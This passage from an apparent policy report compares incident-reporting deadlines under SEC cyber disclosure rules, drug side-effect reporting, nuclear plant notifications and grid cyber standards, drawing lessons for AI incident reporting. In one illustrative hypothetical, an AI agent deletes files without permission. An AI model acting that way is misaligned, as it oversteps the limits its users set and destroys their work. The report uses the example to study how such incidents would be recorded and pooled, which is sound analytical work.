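*SEC Issues New Statement on Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure*, by Kajunski, Bruno and colleagues, describes an "initial flurry" of such voluntary filings. The SEC's staff worried that investors would mistake minor incidents for serious ones. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the division that oversees company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. His statement, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, encouraged them to disclose any others under a different heading, such as Item 8.01, "Other Events". The statement,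 which isn't legally binding, sorts incidents as follows.

| What the company has concluded | Where it discloses | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Material, impact known | Item 1.05 | Four business days from the conclusion |
| Material, impact not yet known | Item 1.05, stating that the impact is unknown | The same, then an amendment within four business days of determining the impact |
| Not yet assessed | Item 8.01, if it chooses | None, but it must still assess materiality without unreasonable delay |
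| Not material | Item 8.01, if it chooses | None, unless it later finds the incident material |

Companies seem to have followed the advice. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five bank and securities trade groups, reports that cyber filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025, while companies had made about 50 under Item 8.01 since the statement. The trade groups conclude that Item 1.05 is unnecessary because companies disclose incidents without it. That conclusion doesn't follow from the counts, because the staff had asked companies to move immaterial incidents out of Item 1.05, and filings under it would be expected to fall even if companies disclosed just as many incidents as before. The counts also can't rule out that companies have become slower to call an incident material.

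An early disclosure under Item 8.01 can contain very little. On 11 March 2026 Stryker, a large medical device maker, disclosed a cyber incident and said it had "not yet determined" whether a material impact was reasonably likely. The next day it published an update on the disruption to its operations under Item 7.01. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of filings data, found no Item 1.05 filing after either disclosure, so an investor who searched only for that item would have missed the incident.

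The same guide describes other 2026 filings. Upbound Group disclosed incidents under Item 8.01 as "not material" on the facts it had, and committed to reassessing them if those facts changed. River Financial filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June and amended the filing three times in the next five weeks. Amgen's Item 1.05 filing in July concerned files that included patients' health information and proprietary data. Amgen could recognise that such files were important without knowing exactly how the intruder had got in, so a materiality trigger can work before attribution is complete.

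### Public reports and confidential ones

Just before the rule took effect, *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (Gerding, 2023) set out the staff's case for it, which is that investors need timely, consistent and comparable information about a risk that can cause large losses. Companies that reported material incidents before 2023 mostly did so in their annual reports, and in varying detail. The SEC also considered letting companies wait for their next quarterly report. Under that option, a company that judged an incident material early in the quarter would tell investors at about the same time as a company that judged a similar incident material at the end, even though the first had known for weeks or months.

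In May 2025, the five trade groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025) announced the campaign. DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025) points out that two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already expressed the same concerns.

One of the trade groups' main complaints is that a company has to commit itself in public before its investigation is finished, while the facts are still changing, and shareholders' lawyers or insurers may later use its words against it. The SEC increased this risk by treating the disclosure as "filed" rather than "furnished", which exposes the company to more liability for errors. The complaint is weaker as an argument against the deadline, because the company has already had time to judge materiality and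 can mark whatever it doesn't know as unknown. But liability gives companies a reason to say as little as possible. As a fallback, the trade groups want the SEC to confirm that its legal protection for forward-looking statements covers companies' predictions about an incident's scope and impact, which might make early filings more informative without delaying them.

Attackers have also used the rule for extortion. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Banks Urge SEC to Repeal Cyber Disclosure Rule* reports the petition's claim that ransomware groups pressure victims by pointing to disclosures the victims haven't made. In November 2023 the group ALPHV announced that it had reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack, although the duty to disclose didn't yet apply to any company. Prompt disclosure removes this threat, but a company still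 deciding whether it must disclose remains exposed to it.

A more serious objection is that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting. The trade groups count at least ten federal rules under which financial institutions must report cyber incidents confidentially. Agencies use these reports to warn other organisations and coordinate a defence. A public filing can alert the attackers before this work is done, and can attract other attackers while the weakness is still open. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA will also require critical infrastructure operators to report confidentially to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours for a ransom payment. In April 2026 the trade groups described that duty as still forthcoming.

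The SEC answers that confidential reports help the government respond, while Item 1.05 informs investors, and that a company may alert the government and similar companies before it has decided whether an incident is material. Gerding (2024) added in a June 2024 statement that SEC rules generally allow companies to share details of an incident privately. The SEC concedes that a filing may still tip off attackers, but considers the risk justified.

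The legal conflict is therefore smaller than the trade groups suggest, but there is still a practical one. A company can give an agency an uncertain early account, with technical details and its best guess at the cause, with little risk that a shareholder will sue over a mistake. It can't safely publish the same account. In an AI incident, a public description of how someone got round a model's safeguards could also help others repeat it before the provider has a fix. A confidential first report followed by a public one would avoid much of that risk, though the public would have to trust the authority to act in the meantime.

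In January 2026 the SEC began a review of Regulation S-K, its main set of disclosure requirements. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) invited comments by 13 April on how to avoid requiring companies to disclose immaterial information. In response, the trade groups again asked for the repeal of Item 1.05. That item belongs to Form 8-K, so changes to Regulation S-K alone would not remove it. According to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*, Commissioner Uyeda's ideas for the review would simplify the annual description of a company's cybersecurity policies.

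The SEC planned an October 2026 proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices," according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). In November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to executive pay disclosure. Item 1.05 is still in force.

### Who controls the start of the clock

Starting the clock when the company judges an incident material spares the public many reports about incidents that turn out to be trivial, and gives the company time to find out what it is reporting. But it also lets the company decide when its own deadline begins, and the company has reasons to begin it late. Failing to file under Item 1.05 does not in itself count as securities fraud, and a late filing doesn't cost the company its access to the SEC's short form for selling new securities. The SEC can still penalise a missing report, but a false or misleading filing also exposes the company to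 shareholders' lawsuits. In the terms of the filing rule, F is modest and c includes the risk of being sued, so a company with a borderline incident may well prefer to keep investigating.

Enforcement is difficult because the SEC has to show that the company knew enough to decide earlier than it did. That takes internal emails and minutes, and a judgment about what a reasonable investor would have wanted to know. Ireland's regulator had an easier task with Twitter because it could point to the day the processor's lawyers recognised a possible data breach. The SEC may also be reluctant to bring such cases. Fenwick's *Securities Law Update* (2025) reports that the SEC dropped its lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds, although that case concerned allegedly misleading statements about security weaknesses before a breach in 2020, not a slow decision on materiality.

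A legislator could keep the materiality judgment but set a deadline for it. If companies had ten days from discovery to decide, and then four business days to file, a material incident would normally become public within about 16 days of discovery. The company could still decide wrongly, but an authority could check the date of discovery against alerts and emails far more easily than it can establish when a delay became unreasonable. The law would also need a default for AI incidents whose materiality is still unclear on the tenth day. Requiring a confidential notice would stop uncertainty from extending the deadline indefinitely, without forcing the company to publish a guess.

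## Drug side effects: seven and fifteen days on suspicion

Unlike a listed company, a drug company has very little say in when its deadline starts. Once it learns that a patient fell seriously ill after taking its medicine, it usually has 15 days to report the case, whether or not it believes the medicine was the cause. A single case seldom shows what caused the illness, because people who take medicines are often ill already and may take several at once. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects, then look for causes by comparing thousands of them.

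The deadlines come from two guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. E2A, from 1994, covers clinical trials, and E2D covers medicines already on the market. The current version of E2D, E2D(R1), took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, according to the EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it the same month. The guidelines are not themselves binding, and the laws that require reporting differ from them in some details.

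### Four facts that start the clock

The FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026) distinguishes adverse events from adverse drug reactions. An adverse event is any medical problem in someone who has taken the medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. It counts as a reaction if a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. When a doctor or patient reports an event to the company unprompted, the company must assume they suspect the medicine, even if they say nothing about the cause. The company can't avoid reporting the event by concluding that its medicine didn't cause it.

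A reportable case needs four elements:

- an identifiable patient, for whom an age, a sex or a set of initials is enough
- an identifiable reporter, who may remain anonymous as long as the company knows that a real person made the report
- at least one suspect medicine
- at least one adverse event or reaction

The first two elements help the company check that the case is genuine, ask further questions and recognise duplicates. A statement such as "twenty patients had seizures" becomes a case only when the company can connect a seizure with a particular patient. A username on an internet forum doesn't establish that a patient exists. The company must try to get any missing element, but the reporting period doesn't start until it has all four.

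The 15-day limit applies to cases that are both serious and unexpected. A case is serious if the patient died, was in danger of dying, had to enter or stay in hospital, suffered lasting disability, had a child with a birth defect, or needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. A reaction is unexpected if the product's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. A company that is unsure must treat the reaction as unexpected. Companies can usually decide within days whether a case meets both conditions, because they need to know only what happened to the patient and what the label says.

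Day zero is the date when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to recognise the four elements. This is stricter than the GDPR, under which a controller's 72 hours normally start only when its processor reports the breach. If a contractor takes ten days to pass on a case, the company has five of its fifteen days left.

### One case from day 0 to day 15

Suppose a company sells a migraine drug whose label doesn't mention liver damage.

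| Day | What happens | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| −21 | A woman of 54 starts taking the drug | None |
| −4 | She enters hospital with acute liver failure | None, because the company doesn't know |
| 0 | A pharmacist describes her case to the company's call centre, which a contractor runs | All four elements are present, so the 15 days start |
| 2 | The contractor forwards the case | The company has 13 days left |
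| 3 | The company asks the hospital about her other medicines, her drinking and tests for viral hepatitis | None |
| 11 | The hospital replies that she had also taken large doses of paracetamol, which can destroy the liver | The report is still due on day 15 |
| 15 | The company files its report | This is the last permitted day |
| 40 | The hospital sends test results that rule out viral hepatitis | A new 15-day period starts, so a follow-up is due by day 55 |

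On day 15 the company can truthfully report what the pharmacist said, the patient's age and sex, the dates, the paracetamol and the absence of hepatitis results. It doesn't have to choose between the two drugs. Under E2D(R1), companies should keep the reporter's own words and avoid inferences, but may add their own clearly labelled assessment.

Medically relevant information received after the first report starts a new reporting period for the follow-up, but correcting a typing error doesn't. A case can also move from the slower category to the 15-day one. If the pharmacist had first reported only nausea and the woman had entered hospital a month later, day zero for the 15-day report would be the day the company learned of her admission.

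In this case, 19 days pass between the hospital admission and the report, and the deadline accounts for 15 of them. That share is much larger than in most data breaches, where detection takes up most of the time, but only because the pharmacist called within four days. A seven-day deadline would reduce the total to 11 days.

### Clinical trials: seven days, then eight more

During a trial, the duty to report falls on the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. Under E2A, which the FDA published as *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), a sponsor must notify regulators of a fatal or life-threatening unexpected reaction, by telephone if it likes, within 7 calendar days of first knowing that the case qualifies. It then has 8 more days to send as complete a report as possible, with an assessment of what the case implies and any earlier experience with similar drugs.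 It has 15 days to report other serious unexpected reactions. These short deadlines are justified because the regulator may need to suspend the trial while other participants are still taking the drug.

If the woman with liver failure had been in a trial, the first notice would have been due by day 7 and the fuller report by day 15. E2A combines a tiered deadline with staged reporting. Severity is easier to judge before the deadline under E2A than under most tiered rules, because the treating doctor knows whether the patient is in danger of dying.

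In trials, either the doctor or the sponsor must also consider it reasonably possible that the drug caused the adverse event. Trial doctors record every adverse event they find, so a record alone doesn't imply that anyone suspects the drug. E2A is inconsistent about what counts as reasonably possible. Its definitions require only that the link "cannot be ruled out", while its reporting standards say there should be facts or arguments to suggest a link. The first test is far easier to meet, since a doctor can hardly ever rule out that a new drug contributed to an illness.

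In a double-blind trial, neither the doctors nor the sponsor knows which patients receive the drug or a placebo. E2A recommends that the sponsor find out for the affected patient before it files, which is a quick check on cause. If the patient had the placebo, there is normally nothing to report. A sponsor that skips this step sends regulators placebo cases and may have to correct the records months later. For an AI incident, a similar check would be whether the AI system or an employee made the disputed decision, which may be clear from a log long before anyone can explain the decision.

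### Expedited reports with little information

By 2010 the FDA was receiving too many trial reports that it couldn't use. That September it published a new rule, which took effect on 28 March 2011. Sponsors had until 28 September 2011 to comply fully, according to slides from CTTI (2021), a partnership that works to improve clinical trials. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* lists among its aims reducing the number of reports that add nothing meaningful to knowledge of a drug. Under the rule, a "reasonable possibility" requires evidence to suggest that the drug caused the event. Sponsors should therefore not send expedited reports of single cases when there is little reason to suspect the drug, as CTTI (2021) summarises it.

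For illnesses that are common among the patients even without the drug, the rule directs sponsors to compare groups instead. In a trial with 1,000 elderly patients on a drug and 1,000 on a placebo, one heart attack in the drug group is almost no evidence that the drug caused it, but twelve in the drug group against three in the placebo group would be good grounds for suspicion.

FDA officials later checked whether the reports had improved. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jonathan Jarow, Sean Khozin and colleagues audited 160 expedited reports, drawn at random from those that the FDA's cancer and blood disease office received in 2015. Only 22 (14%) were informative, and the share among all the office's reports that year was probably between 9% and 20%. The office had received an average of 17,686 such reports a year from 2006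 to 2014, or about 70 every working day. At the audited rate, roughly ten of those 70 would have been informative. Sponsors must also send the reports to the doctors taking part in their trials, who then have to pick out the informative ones themselves.

The annual number of reports per drug under investigation didn't fall after the rule either, but rose slightly. Jarow and colleagues had no comparison group, so the rule may have prevented a larger rise, but the FDA didn't get the reduction it wanted.

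*Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) gives more detail on the audit. Of the 160 reports, 54% described reactions already listed in the documents that sponsors give to trial doctors. A listed reaction isn't "unexpected", and sponsors can check the list, so doubt about cause can't explain most of the over-reporting. Another 38 reports met all three formal criteria, but 16 of these described predictable events, which left the 22 informative ones.

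The officials blamed liability, unclear thresholds for reporting on groups of cases, and differences between countries. A sponsor with trial sites in several countries may find it simplest to apply the loosest standard everywhere. Under the filing rule, failing to report a real reaction is far worse for a sponsor than filing a needless report, so narrowing the definition changes little unless the sponsor trusts the regulator to accept the omission. The cancer office may also be a poor place to test the rule, because cancer patients are so ill that serious events unrelated to the drug are common.

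### Reactions that nobody reports

Companies report too much from trials, where doctors watch patients closely, yet most reactions to marketed drugs go unreported. In the United States, doctors, pharmacists and patients aren't required to report reactions to the manufacturer or the FDA, and the manufacturer's 15-day deadline starts only if someone tells it about the reaction.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Hazell and Shakir, combined 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for reactions, for example in patients' records, and then counted how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions often went unreported too. In five general-practice studies, the median fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for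 the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was still 95% for serious reactions. Nineteen studies that looked for one particular serious reaction to one particular drug had a median of 85%.

These figures overstate the loss because a thorough search finds many mild reactions that doctors already know about. A regulator can do without most of those reports, but the missing reports of hospital cases are harder to excuse.

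Later estimates are similar, even where reporting is compulsory. Swiss law requires doctors and pharmacists to report serious or previously unknown reactions. *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler, 2026) cites a 2023 study which found that, over eight years, doctors and pharmacists reported only 5% of the reactions that put patients in hospital, and 12% of those where the patient died in hospital. In France, *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* used the overlap between several incomplete lists to estimate the total number of kidney injuries caused by drugs. The national reporting database contained 6.1% of that total, while a study that followed patients directly had identified 75%.

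Reporting rates vary widely between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* compares two studies of severe skin reactions. In Canada, only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin come away, reached the national programme over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had reported the severe skin reactions of 71.6% of 81 patients. Nobody could overlook toxic epidermal necrolysis, so the doctors in the unreported Canadian cases must have recognised that something was badly wrong but did not report it.

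Reporting rates vary as widely between reactions to the same type of drug. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) divided the number of events in the FDA's database by estimates of how many patients took each drug, and compared the result with the rate expected from labels and published studies. For statins, which lower cholesterol, between about 0.01% and 44% of the expected events had reached the database, depending on the type of event.

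More reports don't necessarily fill these gaps. The number of reports in the European database grew after a change in EU law in 2012, but *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the growth mainly to non-serious reports from patients and other members of the public.

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health workers don't report side effects, in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. The most common reasons were not knowing what or how to report (56 studies) and a lack of time or interest (55). Uncertainty about the cause was also a common reason. In 29 studies, some respondents were afraid of looking foolish if they reported a mere suspicion. In 22, some believed it was nearly impossible to tell whether a drug had caused a reaction. On average, about a third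 of the respondents in those 22 studies gave this reason.

The reporting systems require only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, but many doctors behave as if they needed proof. The employees and users who see AI incidents first could do the same, even under a law that accepts reports based on suspicion.

Strobel and colleagues surveyed 1,108 Swiss doctors and pharmacists. About 90% rejected the idea that reporting was pointless, but 43% said it took too long and 24% had legal concerns. The median respondent was willing to spend ten minutes on a report, about the minimum a standard report takes. Only about four in ten had learned during their training which reactions to report. Two-thirds wanted the authority to reply with its assessment of how severe the reaction was and whether the drug had caused it. Professional associations distributed the survey and answering was voluntary, so the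 average Swiss doctor is probably less willing to report than these results imply.

### Reports that arrive late

Companies also miss the deadline for cases they do know about. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, checked 1.6 million expedited reports that the FDA received between 2004 and June 2014 against the 15-day limit, counting from the date the manufacturer said it had received each case. According to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*, 9.94% were late, including reports of more than 40,000 deaths. Companies filed 90% of non-fatal cases on time and 88% of fatal ones. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, who had reported the case and whether the report was on paper.

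The gap between cases with and without a death was wider, in relative terms, for the longest delays. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths to the FDA?*, reports that companies took more than 90 days to forward 4% of the cases without a death and almost 6% of those with one. The FDA asks companies to forward the raw information without judging its accuracy or the cause, so even if deaths take longer to verify, that is a poor excuse for a delay of months. The study can't establish the companies' motives. It may also understate the problem, because the companies supply the dates, and the FDA has accused some of them in warning letters of recording a false date of receipt or downgrading serious cases.

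Medical device reporting has the same weakness on a larger scale. Manufacturers have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions, and five working days if somebody must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The same rules apply to AI software that the FDA regulates as a medical device. A study led by Alexander Everhart in *The BMJ* covered 4,432,548 first reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. It measured the time between the date the manufacturer said it was notified and the date the FDA received the report.

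| Time from notification to report | Number of reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts over 1.2 million reports as late, including those without valid dates. Only about 600,000 have dates that show they were late. Of the death reports, 7% were demonstrably late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports, so device makers don't show the bias that Ma and colleagues found among drug companies. This comparison is not very reliable, though, because manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions.

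Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of late medical device reports, and Becton Dickinson alone for 25.2%, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). Many late reports arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports. Its reports had arrived steadily and on time until the month its maker announced a recall, when all the late ones appeared.

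BD told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of 2 million service records going back to 2018, not from customer complaints it had held back. It said it did the review after an inspection in March 2020 and found events that it should have reported. If so, the company had the information for up to two years without recognising it. Searching the records regularly would have shortened that delay, but a shorter filing deadline would not have. AI providers are in a similar position when they store millions of conversations that nobody reads. Lawmakers have to decide whether a company counts as aware of an incident once it holds the record, or only once somebody notices what the record contains.

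Everhart and colleagues wanted the FDA to use its existing enforcement powers and to publish the names of manufacturers with many late reports. They also favoured active surveillance, in which researchers search insurance claims and health records for harm instead of waiting for manufacturers to report it. This would require the records to identify the exact device each patient used.

### How causes emerge from many weak reports

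Even a late, incomplete report can help establish a cause once a regulator pools it with others. The usual method is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether an event makes up a larger share of reports about one drug than of reports about all other drugs.

Suppose a database holds a million reports, of which 2,000 name the migraine drug.

| | Liver failure | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
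| Migraine drug | a = 40 | b = 1,960 |
| All other drugs | c = 4,990 | d = 993,010 |

For the migraine drug, the odds that a report concerns liver failure are 40 to 1,960, or 1 to 49. For the other drugs they are 1 to 199. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the first odds by the second:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = 199 / 49 ≈ 4.1

The ends of the 95% confidence interval are this ratio divided and multiplied by e raised to the power 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), which here gives 3.0 to 5.6. Analysts commonly treat a pair of drug and event as a signal, a suspicion worth investigating, if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. The migraine drug easily meets both conditions, and the analyst could establish this without knowing what had caused any of the 40 cases.

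The ratio compares shares of reports, so even severe under-reporting may leave it unchanged. If doctors report only 6% of all reactions, evenly across drugs and events, all four numbers shrink in proportion and the ratio stays the same, though the smaller numbers make it less precise. Uneven reporting is a bigger problem because it can change the ratio. If a newspaper story about the migraine drug leads doctors to report twice as many of its liver cases, the ratio rises from 4.1 to 8.1, even though the drug is no more dangerous.

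Over-reporting can hide a signal. Suppose the manufacturer, worried about fines, adds 8,000 reports of trivial complaints about the migraine drug. Then b rises to 9,960, the ratio drops to 0.8 and the signal disappears. If every manufacturer filed trivial reports at the same rate, d would rise too and the ratio would hold. Under an AI law, over-reporting by one anxious provider might therefore do more harm than a general excess of reports, at least if the authority used a method of this kind.

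Another bias comes from the reasons people take a drug. Migraine patients often also take paracetamol, as the woman in the example did, and an overdose of it could explain the liver failure. If a pharmacist, a doctor and the patient all report the same case, the duplicates can create false signals. Having an identifiable patient and reporter in each report helps the company or regulator find and merge duplicates.

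Missing details make it harder to correct these biases. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that reports in the Canadian and US databases contained 30% of the information it looked for, compared with 40% in the British database and 51% in the Danish one. It also cites a US study in which 41.4% of manufacturers' reports gave a patient's age and sex, the date of the event and at least one medical term, compared with 86.2% of reports sent directly by patients and health workers. Passing a case through the manufacturer may therefore lose information as well as time.

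A signal doesn't measure risk. *Safety Profile of the Trastuzumab-Based ADCs*, an analysis of cancer drugs in the European database, points out that the number of patients who took the drugs is unknown, and that further studies would be needed to establish any causal link. Forty cases of liver failure would make the migraine drug dangerous if 50,000 patients had taken it, but might be due to chance if 50 million had. The FDA similarly warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that device reports are not meant for evaluating rates of adverse events.

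Patterns like these don't fit the form for individual cases, because they can't be seen in any single patient. E2A gives the example of a known serious reaction becoming more frequent. Companies must tell regulators quickly about such findings, but the guidelines set no fixed number of days. A fixed deadline would be hard to set, since a gradual increase has no obvious day to start counting from.

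### What AI reports would need

Pooling reports would suit AI incidents well, since their causes are often obscure and individual reports prove little. But AI has no good equivalent of the number of patients who took a drug. An exposure could mean a user, a conversation or a single agent action, and these give very different rates. Providers can count requests to their own services, but they don't usually know what each deployer uses the model for. Nobody counts the use of open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

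Drug regulators also have a shared vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which lets a computer recognise that reports from different countries concern the same reaction. AI has no equally established list of events. Suppose eight people report that an agent deleted files without permission, but they use four different descriptions, with two reports for each. No description reaches the minimum of three reports, so the analyst sees no signal.

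The suspect product is also harder to identify in an AI incident. A tablet's active ingredient stays the same for years, and the patient can read its name on the box. Someone refused a loan may not know that an AI system was used in the decision, let alone which model. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, as Grok's did after the edit to its standing instructions. Pooling all reports about "Grok" would mix those from before and after the edit, so each report would need the version, the date and preferably the instructions in force at the time.

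Developers can test a suspected cause more easily than drug companies can, because they can rerun the same model on the same input as many times as they need, while a doctor can't keep reproducing a patient's liver failure to see whether a drug caused it. If the necessary records survive, rerunning the model could turn a weak signal into an established cause within hours.

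## US nuclear plants and power grids: reports within hours

A US nuclear plant has four hours to report an unplanned reactor shutdown, while a drug company has at least seven days to report a death. Engineers can rarely explain a fault within four hours, so the plant first reports what happened by phone and then has 60 days to submit a written report.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, issued a rule on immediate telephone reports in 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* told plants to use a dedicated line to the agency's operations centre, where a duty officer is available 24 hours a day. According to an NRC training manual, the calls are needed because the NRC may have to act immediately to protect the public or may need accurate information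 to respond to public concern.

### What a plant must telephone in

The current rule, 10 CFR 50.72, lists reportable events and sets a deadline for each. The table summarises the eCFR text, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*.

| Deadline | Events |
|---|---|
| Immediately after telling state or local agencies, and within 1 hour of the declaration | The plant declares an emergency of any class |
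| 1 hour | The plant departs from its technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, as the rules allow in an emergency |
| 4 hours | The plant begins a shutdown that its technical specifications require; the protection system shuts down a running reactor; emergency cooling water enters the reactor or should have; the plant plans a news release, or notifies another agency, about a matter of health, safety or the environment |
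| 8 hours | The plant is in a seriously degraded condition, or in an unanalysed one that significantly degrades safety; certain other safety systems start in response to a valid signal; a fault could have prevented a system from performing its safety function; a contaminated person goes to an outside hospital; the plant loses much of its ability to assess or communicate in an emergency |

Operators can recognise most of these events without knowing the cause. They know at once that a reactor has shut down, even if it takes weeks to find the faulty sensor that caused it. The main exceptions are in the eight-hour tier, where someone has to judge whether a fault "could have prevented" a system from working.

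The rule also exempts some events that would otherwise produce many calls. A plant doesn't have to report a system that starts as part of a planned test. It also doesn't have to report the failure of a single component under the safety-function entry if redundant equipment in the same system could have performed the same function.

The news-release entry depends on publicity rather than on physical danger. An AI law could easily copy it, since a provider knows when it is about to publish a statement about an incident.

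The deadlines formally run from when the event occurs. This works in a control room because operators are always on duty and instruments register a shutdown immediately. Some faults still stay hidden for a long time, and the plant must report a listed event if it is discovered within three years of its occurrence.

The duty to report continues after the first call. While the event lasts, the plant must immediately report worsening conditions, the results of its assessments, whether its response is working and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". Under an equivalent AI rule, a provider would have to report immediately that its model was doing something the provider couldn't explain.

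In the three more serious emergency classes, the plant must also activate a data link to the NRC within an hour. The NRC can then follow the plant's condition without relying entirely on phone reports from busy operators.

### Sixty days to look for the cause

A second rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires the plant to submit a Licensee Event Report within 60 days of discovering the event. The report must describe what happened and give the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known. A plant still looking for the cause on day 60 can therefore submit a truthful report on time and supplement it later.

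If a spurious signal starts a safety system other than the reactor protection system, the plant can report it by telephone within the 60 days instead of in writing.

A parallel rule for reactors licensed under a newer part of the regulations, also in the eCFR, requires the plant to state how it discovered each failure or procedural error. If human performance was a root cause, the plant must discuss the circumstances. AI incident forms could include a question about how the organisation discovered the incident, because the answers would show which kinds of monitoring find or miss problems.

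The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) reduced the burden of reporting events with little or no safety significance and extended the deadline for the written report from 30 days to 60. The FDA later tried to reduce needless reports from drug trials by narrowing a definition, but sponsors kept sending them. A regulator that uses a list of reportable events can delete an entry, which leaves companies much less to interpret than a narrower definition does.

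Some problems stay open for far longer than 60 days. On 3 September 2010, the supplier GE Hitachi reported under a separate rule on defects that its guidance to customers on reactor control blades had failed to include the effects of earthquakes. The entry in the NRC's public log, reproduced in *Event Reports For 12/16/2013* (2013), was last updated on 16 December 2013, more than three years later.

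GE Hitachi was in much the same position as an AI provider. An omission in a supplier's guidance can affect every plant that relies on it, and an operator monitoring its own equipment would probably not notice the problem until an earthquake happened.

### Taking a notice back

Plants often have to telephone the NRC before they know whether an event meets the legal definition of a reportable event. The NRC's draft reporting guidance, *NUREG-1022, Rev. 3*, has separate sections on retracting a telephone notice and cancelling a written report. Under the NRC's rule on security events, as reproduced by FindLaw, a plant retracts a report by telephoning the operations centre, identifying the report and giving the reason for withdrawing it. Plants retract notices under 50.72 in the same way.

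In a hypothetical case, a reactor relies on a steam-driven pump to inject cooling water at high pressure after a small pipe break. During a routine test at 10:00, the pump takes 40 seconds to reach full flow, exceeding its 35-second limit. The operators declare it inoperable. Because the system has no second pump, the fault could have prevented the plant from limiting the consequences of an accident, so the plant must call the NRC by 18:00.

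In that call, plant staff can report the time of the test, the pump's performance, the state of the reactor and the other cooling systems available, but not yet why the pump was slow.

Three weeks later, engineers calculate that the reactor core would have stayed covered with water even if the pump had taken 50 seconds. The pump could therefore have done its job, so the event was never reportable under that entry. The plant calls again, cites the calculation and retracts the notice. The public log keeps the original text and adds the retraction.

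The engineers still don't know why the pump was slow, but they could retract their report because they had established what the fault would have done. A fault's effect is sometimes easier to determine than its cause. An AI provider could also retract a report if it could prove from its logs that a faulty model had never reached a user, even if it still couldn't explain the fault.

In the worked example of notices and follow-ups at the start, the authority lost 18 real cases because organisations retracted them by mistake. The NRC has some protection against this because a plant must give its grounds for a retraction, and NRC inspectors stationed at the plants can examine the calculation and the pump.

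### A power grid with nothing to report

Grid operators also had a one-hour deadline, but for two years nobody filed a report. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Under the standard then in force, a utility had to report a cyber incident within an hour of determining that the incident had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks".

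In 2015 and 2016, no incident met that threshold. An intruder could have passed through a utility's firewall and explored its network without triggering a report, as long as the grid kept working. NERC warned that the absence of reportable incidents didn't necessarily mean the risk was low. It recommended including incidents that had no consequences but might be precursors to something worse.

FERC followed that advice in Order 848, FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018). It directed NERC to make four changes:

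- utilities would also report compromises, and attempted compromises, of the electronic perimeter around their control systems or of the systems that guard it, such as firewalls
- each report would contain certain minimum information, so that analysts could compare incidents
- deadlines would depend on severity
- reports would go to the Department of Homeland Security as well as to the industry's own information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC, and NERC would publish an anonymised summary each year

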